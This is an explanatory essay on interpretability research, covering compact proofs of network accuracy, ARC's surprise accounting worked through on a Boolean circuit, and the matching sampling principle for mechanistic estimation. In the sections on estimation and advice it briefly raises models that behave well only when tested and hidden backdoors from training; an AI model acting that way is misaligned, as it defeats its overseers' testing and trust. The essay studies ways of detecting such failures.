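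∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

The network uses four values of k, and for these the rectangles miss the true area by 3% to 5%. Using a calculation whose length grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the researchers could prove only that the error is at most 48% to 70%. Their proof allows for the curve moving away from the top of every rectangle at its steepest possible slope. In the real network, overlaps between rectangles in some places partly cancel gaps in others, but the researchers knew of no quick way to calculate by how much. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron matched the expected pattern of frequencies. Where the approximation was good in those networks, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that didn't use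 any understanding of the network.

Guarantees can be much tighter when an explanation fits a network closely. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealized network, checks it with a single run, and bounds how far the real network can differ from it. This took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force. The average guarantee was 50.4%, with bounds near 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. Many of the failures were networks that did not follow the explanation, and without them the average was 91.7%.

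An older explanation of the same networks gave a guarantee of 0% every time. Experiments that disturbed the networks' internals had not exposed its gaps, and they gave similar results on a network where it could not be correct. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues therefore regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation. They are more cautious about a poor bound, because someone may have translated a sound explanation into a proof too pessimistically.

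All these researchers wrote their proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The method gives meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model. The error after each layer is at most

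(error after the previous layer) × K + (new error in this layer),

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2, an error in the first layer could grow about a thousandfold over the next ten. The researchers expect better ways of splitting up the activations to shrink the errors, but current crosscoders leave them too large for a useful guarantee on any full language model.

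### The case against proofs and the case for them

ARC's objection to proofs goes beyond the looseness of any particular bound. A proof has to account for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behavior in question. Often these do no harm simply because they have no pattern, which is as hard to prove here as it is for the digits of π. The Collatz conjecture, another of ARC's examples, is that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. If you treat the remainders as random, each odd number leads to another odd number about three quarters as large on average, so the sequence should shrink. Nobody has turned this into a proof, and some natural generalizations are known to be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

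Gross and colleagues partly agree. They speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. But their results show only that their own methods cannot control the errors, and a better proof might exist. The rearrangement networks suggest that proofs work where a network has a clean structure and researchers have found all of it. ARC is pessimistic because it expects large networks not to be like this, and no one has yet challenged that expectation with a compact proof for a complete multilayer language model.

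The best argument for proofs is that they are reliable even when an adversary chooses the explanation. Selected arguments can mislead a heuristic estimator even if they are all true, as with the twenty square roots. In the work on rearrangements, the checking program must return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives, so a dishonest or mistaken explanation can weaken the bound but not make it false. This matters if an AI system produces the explanations. The Topos Institute slides discuss a possible automated pipeline run by advanced AI, and describe formal proof as the highest standard of trustworthiness for its results.

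An adversary may also choose the inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verification software to find circuits in image networks that provably agree with the full network for every input within a small distance of chosen examples. Circuits that matched the network only on sampled inputs stopped matching it after tiny changes to those inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to the attention heads of pretrained transformers. In one example, a researcher relying on a standard measure of importance removes the wrong one of two heads, which makes the network easier to attack. An estimate of average accuracy would not reveal this, because the attacker's inputs may be too rare to affect the average.

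These guarantees cover only small neighborhoods of known inputs, but ARC is concerned about networks that behave differently on inputs unlike any their developers tried. A proof about such inputs needs a precise definition of which inputs it covers and what counts as a failure. Both are easy to define for the task of finding the largest of four numbers. For a language model, no one has a formal definition of a dangerous answer, and a proof cannot rule out failures that its statement omits. The bound must also be high enough to be useful. Even the 95.3% guarantee on the small transformer is an average over all inputs, so an attacker could search for failures among the 790,000 inputs the proof leaves undecided.

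Some researchers who work on compact proofs would accept a mix of proof and estimate. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about the noise with heuristic estimates of its typical effect, and the Topos slides list sampling and retraining as other ways to deal with it. A proof could then cover the structure that researchers understand, and an estimate could cover the rest. But the result would not be a guarantee, because an adversary could hide a failure in the part treated as noise.

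## Surprise accounting: measuring an explanation in bits

A compact proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees are measured in different units, so these two numbers alone cannot determine whether making a proof four million times shorter than brute force justifies a guarantee 4.6 points lower. Jacob Hilton, who wrote the 2024 post in which ARC proposed heuristic explanations, described a method that scores an explanation in a single unit, bits, which ARC calls surprise accounting.

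The unit is the bit. In information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, a one-in-a-thousand event about 10 bits, and a certain event none. Surprises of independent events add up, because their probabilities multiply, so ten heads in a row carry 10 bits. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

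The first term counts the unexplained coincidences that the explanation relies on. If it needs two weights to have the same sign, and they could just as easily have had opposite signs, that coincidence has probability 1/2 and adds 1 bit. The second term is how surprising the phenomenon remains to someone who has the explanation. ARC compares the first term to the length of a proof and the second to the looseness of its bound. A lower total means a better explanation.

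### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton illustrates the method with a circuit that has eight TRUE or FALSE inputs. It is built from AND and OR gates, with NOTs on some of the wires. The top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs through four gates, then two, then one, and a final gate combines the two results. The choice of gates and the placement of the NOTs look random, yet the output is TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

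Without any explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, which is 1 bit. The explanation contributes 0 bits and the 256 outputs add 1 bit each, so the total surprise is 256 bits. A brute-force proof would also have to check 256 cases.

A first explanation is that the final gate is an OR. It could as easily have been an AND, so noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, for each input to the circuit:

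1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

The second explanation adds a pattern in the NOTs, found by comparing each wire in the top half with the wire in the same place in the bottom half. In the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In the seven later pairs, including the two wires into the final gate, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. Each of these 15 facts had a probability of 1/2, so together they add 15 bits, bringing the explanation to 16 bits.

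The NOTs make the two halves tend to disagree. The paired wires from the inputs always carry opposite values, which is a correlation of −1. What happens next depends on the two gates they feed:

- If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are still always opposite.
- If both are ANDs, their outputs are never TRUE together. If both are ORs, they are TRUE together half the time. The average of these two cases is 1/4, the same as for two unrelated coins, so the correlation vanishes.

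The explanation includes nothing about the gates yet, so each of the two possibilities has probability 1/2 and the correlation halves to −0.5. It halves again at each of the next two layers, to −0.25 and then −0.125 for the two wires into the final OR.

An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE. For two unrelated wires that are each FALSE half the time, the probability of this is 0.25. A correlation changes it by the correlation times the product of the two standard deviations, which are both 1/2:

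probability that both are FALSE = 0.25 − 0.125 × (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.21875.

The chance of TRUE therefore rises from 0.75 to 0.78125, and the total is

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.

The 15 extra bits in the explanation have removed just over 15 bits from the phenomenon, so this step barely pays for itself.

The third explanation adds that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs of gates, so the explanation takes 16 + 7 = 23 bits. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of "a AND b" is "NOT a OR NOT b", and the negation of "a OR b" is "NOT a AND NOT b". Applying these laws gate by gate, starting from the inputs, shows that the bottom half is the negation of the top half. The OR of a statement and its negation is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

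| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Chance of TRUE on each input | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, though ARC notes that the best explanation need not be one in general.

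### When to stop looking

An explanation that leaves no surprise may still rely on more coincidences than it needs. ARC tests for this by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the phenomenon. Bits of optimization measure how strongly an object was selected from random alternatives. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks applies 10 bits.

Hilton built the top half of the circuit by choosing 7 gates and the NOTs on 14 wires at random. These 21 choices involved no selection, because any outcome would have worked. He then made the bottom half the negation of the top, which fixed another 21 choices, and made the final gate an OR. A random circuit would meet those 22 conditions with probability 2⁻²², which amounts to 22 bits of selection. The explanation takes 23 bits. The extra bit is for the pair of wires into the final gate, which Hilton's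 list of random choices leaves out. He argues that when the explanation's bits match the bits of selection, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) uses this test to define full understanding. A network is fully understood when someone has a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that selected the network. Nobody knows that number exactly for a trained network, but it cannot exceed the number of bits needed to write down the weights. The Boolean circuit has 15 gates and 30 wires that may carry a NOT, which makes 45 binary choices, or 45 bits. A 107-bit explanation is therefore incomplete, which a researcher could tell without knowing how Hilton built the circuit. For a trained network with ten parameters, ARC counted about 40 bits of total surprise and thought this plausibly matched the optimization.

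Some behavior has no better explanation than chance. If the circuit computed one output bit of a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect to do better than treating the output as random. Suppose 131 of the 256 outputs were TRUE. Under the presumption of independence, the expected number is 128 with a standard deviation of 8, so 131 needs no explanation. The exact list of outputs would still have 1 bit of surprise per output, but nobody selected the function to produce that list. By the same reasoning, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of facts that a network has memorized if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

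Hilton wrote that the circuit had no further structure to exploit unless his construction was accidentally redundant. It was redundant, because NOTs deep inside a circuit are unnecessary. De Morgan's laws let us move a NOT from a gate's output to its two inputs by swapping AND with OR, and we can repeat this until every NOT is on a wire that comes straight from an input. In its later work on trained networks, ARC counted zero bits for rewriting a network in an exactly equivalent form, as long as the procedure did not depend on the weights. If this rewriting also counts as zero bits, the explanation needs only the final OR, eight opposite pairs of inputs and seven opposite pairs of gates, for a total of 16 bits.

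Once no NOTs remain inside the circuit, changing an AND to an OR can only turn FALSE outputs into TRUE ones. The explanation therefore only requires each pair of gates to include at least one OR, rather than requiring the two gates to be opposite. Each pair meets this condition with probability 3/4, which is 0.415 bits of surprise, so the total falls further, to 1 + 8 + 7 × 0.415, or about 11.9 bits.

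Circuits of this kind that always output TRUE are in fact fairly common. Let m be the probability that, for two random trees of gates on the same inputs, at least one is TRUE whatever the inputs are. For a single input, m is 1/2, because the two wires have to be opposite. Each new layer joins two smaller pairs of trees. If both new gates are ORs, one of the smaller pairs has to have the property, which has probability 2m − m². If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, both smaller pairs need it, which has probability m². If both are ANDs, the larger pair never has it. Averaging over the four equally likely combinations of gates gives

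new m = (m² + 2m)/4,

so m goes from 0.5 to 0.313, 0.181 and 0.098 over three layers. Halving this for the chance that the final gate is an OR gives 4.9%, or about one circuit in twenty. Many of these circuits are always TRUE for a simpler reason, such as an input and its negation both reaching the output through OR gates alone.

So two different numbers could serve as the bits of optimization. Hilton applied 22 bits by building the circuit by hand, but someone who drew random circuits until one was always TRUE would apply only about 4.3. The 23-bit explanation roughly matched the first number, yet a shorter explanation of 11.9 bits still existed. Training selects a network for its behavior, so the second number seems more relevant to neural networks. Measured against 4.3 bits, even the 11.9-bit explanation falls short of full understanding, although it proves that the circuit always outputs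 TRUE.

### Explaining a circuit without replacing it

ARC's formula resembles two older methods for choosing a statistical model. The minimum description length principle favors the model that takes the fewest bits in total to write down the model and then the data with the model's help. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is similar. For a model with k fitted parameters and n data points, in bits, it amounts to

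(k/2) × log₂ n + log₂(1/L),

where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. ARC itself notes the similarity to BIC.

The Boolean circuit shows how surprise accounting differs from BIC. If the data are the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, a coin that always lands on TRUE fits them perfectly, and its one parameter adds (1/2) × log₂ 256 = 4 bits under BIC. Hilton made the same point when a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length. The shortest model of these outputs is a circuit that ignores its input and outputs TRUE, or "x₁ OR NOT x₁" if it has to consist of gates. Such a model fits the outputs perfectly but contains no information about Hilton's circuit. Minimum description length is a way to choose a model for some data, whereas surprise accounting is a way to evaluate explanations of why an existing model behaves as it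 does.

Surprise accounting has to restrict what counts as an explanation. Otherwise, the short sentence "the output is always TRUE" would leave no surprise. ARC excludes it by counting the surprise of every calculation or check that has a surprising result. Confirming the sentence from the circuit's behavior requires running all 256 inputs, which adds 256 bits. The sentence would add few bits only if it followed from facts about the gates, and those facts would then be the explanation.

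The method also needs a phenomenon that researchers already know to be real. Checking every input is easy when there are 256, but impossible for a large network. Hilton suggests starting from a claim that sampling supports, for example that a model fails less than once in a million runs, and looking for the explanation of that claim with the lowest total surprise. The explanation then gives a separate estimate of the failure rate. If someone had established only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of its inputs, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one, and it would show that the circuit outputs TRUE on all of them.

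In 2024 ARC hoped to automate the search for explanations. A researcher would write a generic explanation with adjustable parameters, such as whether each pair of wires in the circuit is the same or different. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, would adjust those parameters to minimize total surprise. ARC expected to have to do this while the network was training, so that the explanation could account for how training had optimized the network, including any hidden backdoor.

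### What counts as one bit

The final OR gate adds one bit of surprise because the calculation allows only AND and OR gates, with equal probability. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, the same observation would add 4 bits. If nine circuits in ten ended with an OR gate, it would add 0.15 bits. A stricter accounting might also count the bits needed to specify which of the 15 gates the observation is about, which could add almost 4 more. The surprise depends on the reference class, meaning the set of alternatives that the circuit might have been, and Hilton acknowledged that the choice of class was somewhat arbitrary. Here the class consists of circuits in which each gate is randomly an AND or an OR and each wire randomly has a NOT or doesn't.

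He wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, and perhaps subjective ones that correspond to no precise probability distribution, rather than require one reference class for everything. He called the arbitrariness an obstacle to formalizing both heuristic explanations and surprise accounting. ARC was preparing a paper on such questions at the time, but he said the core issue remained unresolved.

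The reference class also affects the starting figure of 256 bits, which treats the outputs for different inputs as separate coin flips even though they all come from the same few gates. Someone who knew only that one in twenty such circuits always outputs TRUE would be surprised by about 4.3 bits, less than the total for any explanation in the table, but wouldn't know why this particular circuit does so. A low total therefore shows understanding only if the default assumptions don't already contain the answer.

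Neural networks raise further difficulties because their weights are continuous. In its work on trained networks, ARC counted 1 bit for checking a weight's sign, and about 11 bits for finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2¹¹. The 11 bits are reasonable if the numbers were equally likely to fall anywhere in their range. A researcher with reason to think that training pushes the two together would count fewer.

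Correlations are harder to price. For the Boolean circuit, it makes no difference whether the cost of an observation is the space needed to write it down or the information it adds to the default assumptions. There are four possible combinations for a pair of gates, each with probability 1/4. Once the explanation establishes that the gates are opposite, two combinations remain with probability 1/2 each, and the gain is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit, the same as the space needed to record "opposite". For two Gaussian activations, the two costs can differ. An instruction to track their correlation might take one bit to write, while the information it adds is

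−(1/2) × log₂(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation. That is 0.007 bits per input for a correlation of 0.1, and 2.8 bits for a correlation of 0.99.

The score also depends on how many inputs we include. The circuit has exactly 256, but a network with Gaussian inputs has infinitely many. If n is the number of observed circuit outputs, the final OR explanation scores 1 + 0.415n bits, while the complete explanation scores 23 bits for any n. With 50 observations, the OR explanation has the better (lower) score, at about 21.8 bits, but from 54 onward the complete explanation scores better. If n has no limit, any explanation that leaves even a slight surprise per input has an infinite score.

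ARC avoids this for trained networks by scoring only the network's accuracy, measuring how surprising the true accuracy is given the estimate and its uncertainty. The estimator therefore has to return a range of possible values with probabilities, not only a best guess as the estimator G does. Suppose the default assumptions spread the accuracy evenly over a thousand possible values. The surprise of the true value is then about 10 bits, and an explanation that narrows the range to ten values reduces it by 6.6 bits. A 40-bit explanation would add more bits than it could remove from such a vague default. It could reduce the total only if the default was confident and wrong, for instance if it gave a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the network's actual accuracy.

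Surprise accounting also ignores how much computation an explanation requires. Suppose an explanation lists all 45 binary choices in the Boolean circuit and then computes each output. If the steps after reading the gates add no surprise, the total is 45 bits, and brute force looks fairly good. If each of the 256 results counts as a surprising check, the total is at least 256 bits. ARC counts surprise for comparisons between particular parameters but not for deductions that don't depend on a network's parameters, and computing an output from a complete list of gates has elements of both. Counting computation time would clearly separate brute force from checking the patterns, because running all the inputs takes 256 × 15 = 3,840 gate evaluations, while checking the patterns takes 23 comparisons.

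Later thinking at ARC gives computation a larger role. In a personal overview of ARC's research, published by ARC in 2026, one of its researchers suggests that the best way to describe structure is probably some form of compression. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is the natural starting point, but it is close to its maximum for a random string, which has no structure to explain. A related notion, sophistication, counts only the part of the description that captures the pattern, not the random remainder. In Hilton's circuit, the pattern is that the bottom half negates the top, and the remainder is the 21 random choices in the top half.

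Very short descriptions can be useless in practice. AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without any training data, has a very short description, since the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it. But learning anything about the network from that description would require repeating the training. The researcher tentatively proposes using a series of descriptions, each longer than the last and quicker to run.

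### The shift to squared error

Since ARC turned to comparisons with random sampling in 2025, it has relied more on another measure, the average squared error of an estimate for a given amount of computation. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), an ARC researcher credits most of that year's progress to the new goal of competing with sampling, which was more concrete than earlier goals and closer to useful applications.

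Squared error is easier to work with because it avoids most of the decisions described above, such as choosing a reference class or deciding how many bits to assign to a coincidence. A researcher runs the estimator on many networks, compares the results with their true averages, and records how much computation each estimate took. Squared error also makes chance facts easier to handle. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs but only 10 of them matter, and by chance it outputs TRUE on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those 10. This differs from 50% by one percentage point, which is less than the typical random deviation of 1.6 points, so there is no structural reason for it. *Competing with sampling* leaves such facts out of the explanation, which only has to include the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant. The estimator finds the 49% by computing all 1,024 cases.

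Squared error is simple, but it has no equivalent of full understanding. An estimate can beat sampling while large parts of the network remain unexplained, and its error does not show how much structure is still to be found. ARC still uses surprise accounting for that purpose. The 2026 overview reports that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into a better estimate. It describes finding good examples on simple models of computation as a goal, and continued failure to find them as a serious warning sign.

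## The matching sampling principle

Before 2025, ARC had no definite benchmark for judging the squared error of its estimates. Random sampling is a natural one because it works on any function that a computer can run, and its expected squared error is σ²/n. It is also the method that ARC wants to replace. Developers could use random samples to estimate how often a model produces catastrophic outputs, then adjust its weights until the estimate is close to zero, but *Competing with sampling* notes that this is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare.

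In October 2025, Hilton presented the conjecture that came out of this change, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle, in *Low probability estimation*. The conjecture is that if someone can estimate a quantity by random sampling, then some mechanistic algorithm can estimate it just as well, though the algorithm may first need a person to point out structure. Hilton prefers this goal to bits of surprise because accurate estimates are obviously useful, whereas ARC had struggled to say why an explanation needed to meet one formal requirement rather than another. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC wrote that it believes it discovered the details behind its later results on random networks only because it had made sampling the benchmark.

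### Stating the principle

A network with architecture M and weights θ produces the output M_θ(x) on an input x, which consists of random bits. Realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, also fit this setup if we treat a generative model that produces them from random bits as the first part of the network. The goal is to estimate the average output over all x. A tolerance ε sets the computational budget. Sampling with 1/ε² inputs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so ε = 0.01 means 10,000 runs.

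ARC's first version of the principle was as follows. For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every setting of the weights θ, there is a string of advice π, at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

1. G(θ, π, ε) takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² × Var[M_θ(x)], which is what sampling achieves on average.
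3. It is mechanistic.

The order of these conditions matters. A single estimator has to work for all weights of a given architecture, including the most difficult ones. The advice may depend on the weights, but the same advice has to work for every tolerance. ARC limits the advice's length partly because it hopes to build the advice during training, when each update has to take little compute. It also thinks that an object's structure never takes much more space to describe than the object itself, and that an exception would be an "outrageous coincidence". The advice doesn't have to be human-readable, and may be as large and incomprehensible as the network.

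This version is flawed because the advice can simply contain the answer. If the average output is 0.42, the advice can be the very short string "0.42", which G can copy out immediately with no error. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction to the idea, adds that it makes no difference whether the number came from an oracle or from a thousand years of computation. Either way, the number contains nothing about how the network works.

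ARC's repair is to split the input into two parts, a context c and the remaining random bits x. The estimator now has to give the average over x for a context drawn at random, and its error has to match sampling on average over contexts:

average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M_θ(c, x)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var_x[M_θ(c, x)].

For a language model, c could be a prompt and x the random choices the model makes while writing its answer. The advice cannot depend on c, so it would have to contain a table with one entry for each context. For 40-bit contexts, the table would have about 1.1 trillion entries, far too many for a network with a billion weights.

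The condition has to hold only on average over contexts. If it had to hold for every context, M could treat c as a program and run it on x, and G would have to handle the hardest possible program without any advice about it. The repair still allows some cheating, because the advice can be the answer itself for weights that make the network ignore c. But the same G must handle weights for which the answer varies with c, so the principle is no longer trivially true.

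In one special case, M runs θ as a program for at most a million steps. An estimator that succeeds here would succeed for any architecture, because each network can be rewritten as a program of about the same length. In another case, the program is the random context and θ is empty, so there is no advice. G would have to converge to the right average for every program, however slowly, and would probably have to search for structure by itself. *Competing with sampling* calls this claim "arguably bold". ARC's work on random networks also uses the form without advice, as does its work on problems such as the overlap of random half-spaces, described in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*.

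### What "mechanistic" means

Without the third condition, the principle would be almost trivial, because G could average the network's outputs on 1/ε² pseudorandom inputs and meet the time limit and, typically, the error limit. The principle therefore depends on the meaning of "mechanistic", which ARC still cannot define formally. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator is deductive in the sense of the 2022 paper, so it has to use the reason why the average is what it is.

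Suppose the advice supports a default estimate of 0 for a network's average output and contains nothing else about its structure. G runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 computed outputs add 100 to the total and every other output keeps its default value of 0. With n = 100, that is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. ARC believes such a network would have a short explanation of why its output is always 1, and G could return 1 once it had that explanation. A person who saw the 100 results would have good reason to look for one.

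ARC's 2026 research overview applies the same rule to estimating the average of the Liouville function, λ(i), over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(6) = +1, but λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The default assumption is that both values are equally common and that the values for different numbers are unrelated, so the estimate starts at 0. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, eight have the value +1 and twelve have −1, for a total of −4. Dividing this total by the 20 numbers checked treats them as representative and gives an estimate of −0.2. The mechanistic estimate instead divides it by all 2³⁰ numbers, which gives about −0.000000004.

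If the values really behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero. Sampling would need about a billion evaluations to be that accurate, while the default estimate needs none. But the default estimate could be far off, since nobody has proved that the values are unrelated. ARC holds that if they are related, some argument explains how, and someone could give that argument to the estimator as advice.

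G may choose at random which numbers to check. A mechanistic method can use randomness to decide what to examine, as long as it does not assume that what it leaves unexamined looks the same. *Competing with sampling* offers a simpler test, that a mechanistic method avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, but acknowledges that this test is not entirely correct.

The rule also applies inside a network. If a neuron in layer 6 is correlated with one in layer 8 on 100 inputs, G may not assume that they are correlated in general, even if it drew the 100 samples from a distribution over layer 4 that it had calculated mechanistically. ARC is this strict because it worries about models that behave well only when someone is testing them, and a component's behavior on a sample could mislead in the same way. The overview describes the aim as breaking a network into pieces that are each simple and independent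 of one another. Studying one neuron at a time would not be enough, because harmful behavior could come from how neurons interact.

One objection to the conjecture is that nobody can prove or refute it while "mechanistic" is undefined. If an algorithm matches sampling, a critic can dismiss it as a form of sampling. Hilton replies that ARC can confidently classify most methods and now finds very few edge cases, though he concedes that outsiders have no definition they could check for themselves. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation* explains the word as "feels pretty different from sampling" and suggests judging a borderline method by whether it helps with the tasks ARC cares about. The vagueness has done little harm so far because ARC's estimates for random networks never run the network on any input. It will matter more for a method that combines deduction with many runs of a trained network.

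### From matching to beating

ARC wants an estimator that is much better than sampling on trained networks, but the principle only requires one that is no worse. ARC expects that an estimator meeting this requirement would also be much better on trained networks, and its reasons start with how a deductive method could match sampling at all.

A Boolean circuit with 100 inputs might output TRUE 49% of the time when the default assumptions suggest 50%. About 10,000 random runs are enough to detect the difference, since the typical error is then half a percentage point. The difference may arise because different gates use the same input, as in the 2022 paper's three-input circuit. In that case, advice identifying the shared input corrects the estimate without any runs.

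The other possibility is that only 10 of the circuit's 100 inputs matter and the 49% arises by chance from the 1,024 combinations of those 10. Without advice, running this circuit would be almost useless to G, because each run determines only one of 2¹⁰⁰ outputs. Once the advice shows that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, each run determines the output for 1/1,024 of all inputs. If G has time for only n runs, it computes n of the combinations and counts the rest as 50%. Averaged over circuits whose 1,024 outputs are random, its expected squared error is (1,024 − n)/(4 × 1,024²), compared with 1/(4n) for sampling.

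| Runs | Typical error of sampling (percentage points) | Typical error of G with advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

Sampling comes closest at 512 runs, when G has computed half the combinations, but its typical error is still twice G's. *Competing with sampling* uses this case to explain why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. When the budget is a substantial fraction of the runs needed to settle a network's unstructured randomness, even the best mechanistic estimate may be only slightly better than sampling. At other budgets the advantage is much larger. Sampling doesn't benefit from a network's structure, so ARC expects that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling even on the worst networks will be much more accurate than sampling on trained networks, which are highly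 structured.

This is a hope rather than a deduction. An estimator that matched sampling's error on every network would satisfy the principle. The time limit allows any fixed multiple of sampling's running time, so an estimator that took a thousand times as long would still qualify.

The circuit is also an unusually favorable example. Its advice is one short fact, and the rest is chance, so a guess of 50% is already close. Training selects a network's weights, so the network's behavior departs from the default assumptions in many systematic ways, and the advice has to cover them. Suppose the advice omits a mechanism that shifts the average by two percentage points. Further runs hardly improve G's estimate, because each determines a negligible share of the outputs, but sampling's typical error falls below two points after 625 runs and keeps shrinking. An incomplete explanation can therefore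 do worse than sampling, and incomplete explanations are likely when a network has many small mechanisms. *Competing with sampling* argues that if G does worse than sampling, the advice must have left out some structure. That may be right, but it means no single failure can count as evidence against the principle.

Squared error is also a weak test for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* describes a four-digit lock that opens on one combination in 10,000. Guessing that it never opens is off by only 0.0001, and random sampling does no better until it has made 10,000 attempts. Similarly, an estimator that returns zero for a one-in-a-billion catastrophe matches sampling at every budget up to about a billion runs. It has to do better only at larger budgets, where sampling would start to find the catastrophe too. X-raying the lock and finding that the first digit must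 be 8 would cut the search to 1,000 combinations, but the principle does not guarantee that kind of advantage.

In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC believes a stronger conjecture than the principle, that for all problems the accuracy of mechanistic estimates improves faster with computation than that of the best empirical method. The discussion below the post uses the example of a chess program. A good explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. Hilton says that the strongest forms of the conjecture would have to beat every sampling method, including importance sampling, which draws more often from the inputs likely to cause a rare event. ARC has beaten ordinary sampling on random networks, which have no learned structure to find. Hilton acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated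 the principle for realistic transformers.

### Advice that nobody can check

The principle does not require G to verify its advice. This looks like a serious weakness, because false advice could make a heuristic estimator return any estimate, and even true arguments can mislead it if they are chosen selectively.

*Competing with sampling* defends the choice with the case of unlucky weights. Suppose each setting of an architecture's 100 bits of weights gives an unrelated random function, with a TRUE or FALSE output for each of 2²⁰ (about a million) inputs. Most of these functions output TRUE on almost exactly half their inputs. Of all 2¹⁰⁰ functions, the one whose average is furthest from 50% will be about 11.5 standard deviations away, or 0.56 percentage points. It has no structure that could explain this, so the only advice G could check is that the function is random, which supports an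 estimate of 50%. Sampling is more accurate than that after about 8,000 runs. At 10,000 runs its typical error is 0.5 points, and G would have to compute more than 100,000 outputs to get as close. If the advice can state without support that the function is unlucky and what its average is, G matches sampling immediately.

A version of the principle with verifiable advice would therefore have to give G more time, by a factor equal to the length of the weights. For a network with a billion weights, that factor is at least a billion, and *Competing with sampling* doubts that this is practical. ARC generally wants advice to describe structure and leave out accidents, but because of this problem it now makes an exception for accidents that someone, or some training process, selected for.

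ARC's other reply is that an algorithm could produce the advice by following the network's training. ARC could then ask for a guarantee that the resulting estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training, and nobody would need to check each piece of advice. This is a reasonable answer when developers run the algorithm themselves, but unlike compact proofs, it doesn't protect against advice from an untrusted source.

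In one possible design, the advice would be a compressed copy of the weights, and G would check that it expands quickly into the originals before using it. The hope is that any structure that could mislead the estimator also makes the weights compressible. If so, a fully compressed copy would have no such structure, and a method that works on typical random programs would work on it. This design requires a method for incompressible programs in general, which ARC does not have.

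### Existence and discovery

Even if the principle is true, it establishes only that good advice exists. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from the new code except what it outputs for each input. The original program might be excellent advice for estimating the average output of the rewritten one, but nobody could recover the original from the rewritten code. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, analyzing the resulting network would be hopeless.

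Christiano thinks explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that they can be found. ARC plans to record structure as training creates it. It has also stated a second version of the principle, in which the search for advice may take at most a fixed multiple of the training time.

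## Estimating the average output of random networks

Networks with random weights have no learned structure for advice to describe, so they are a natural first test of the matching sampling principle. ARC compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network has random weights before training. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each training step.

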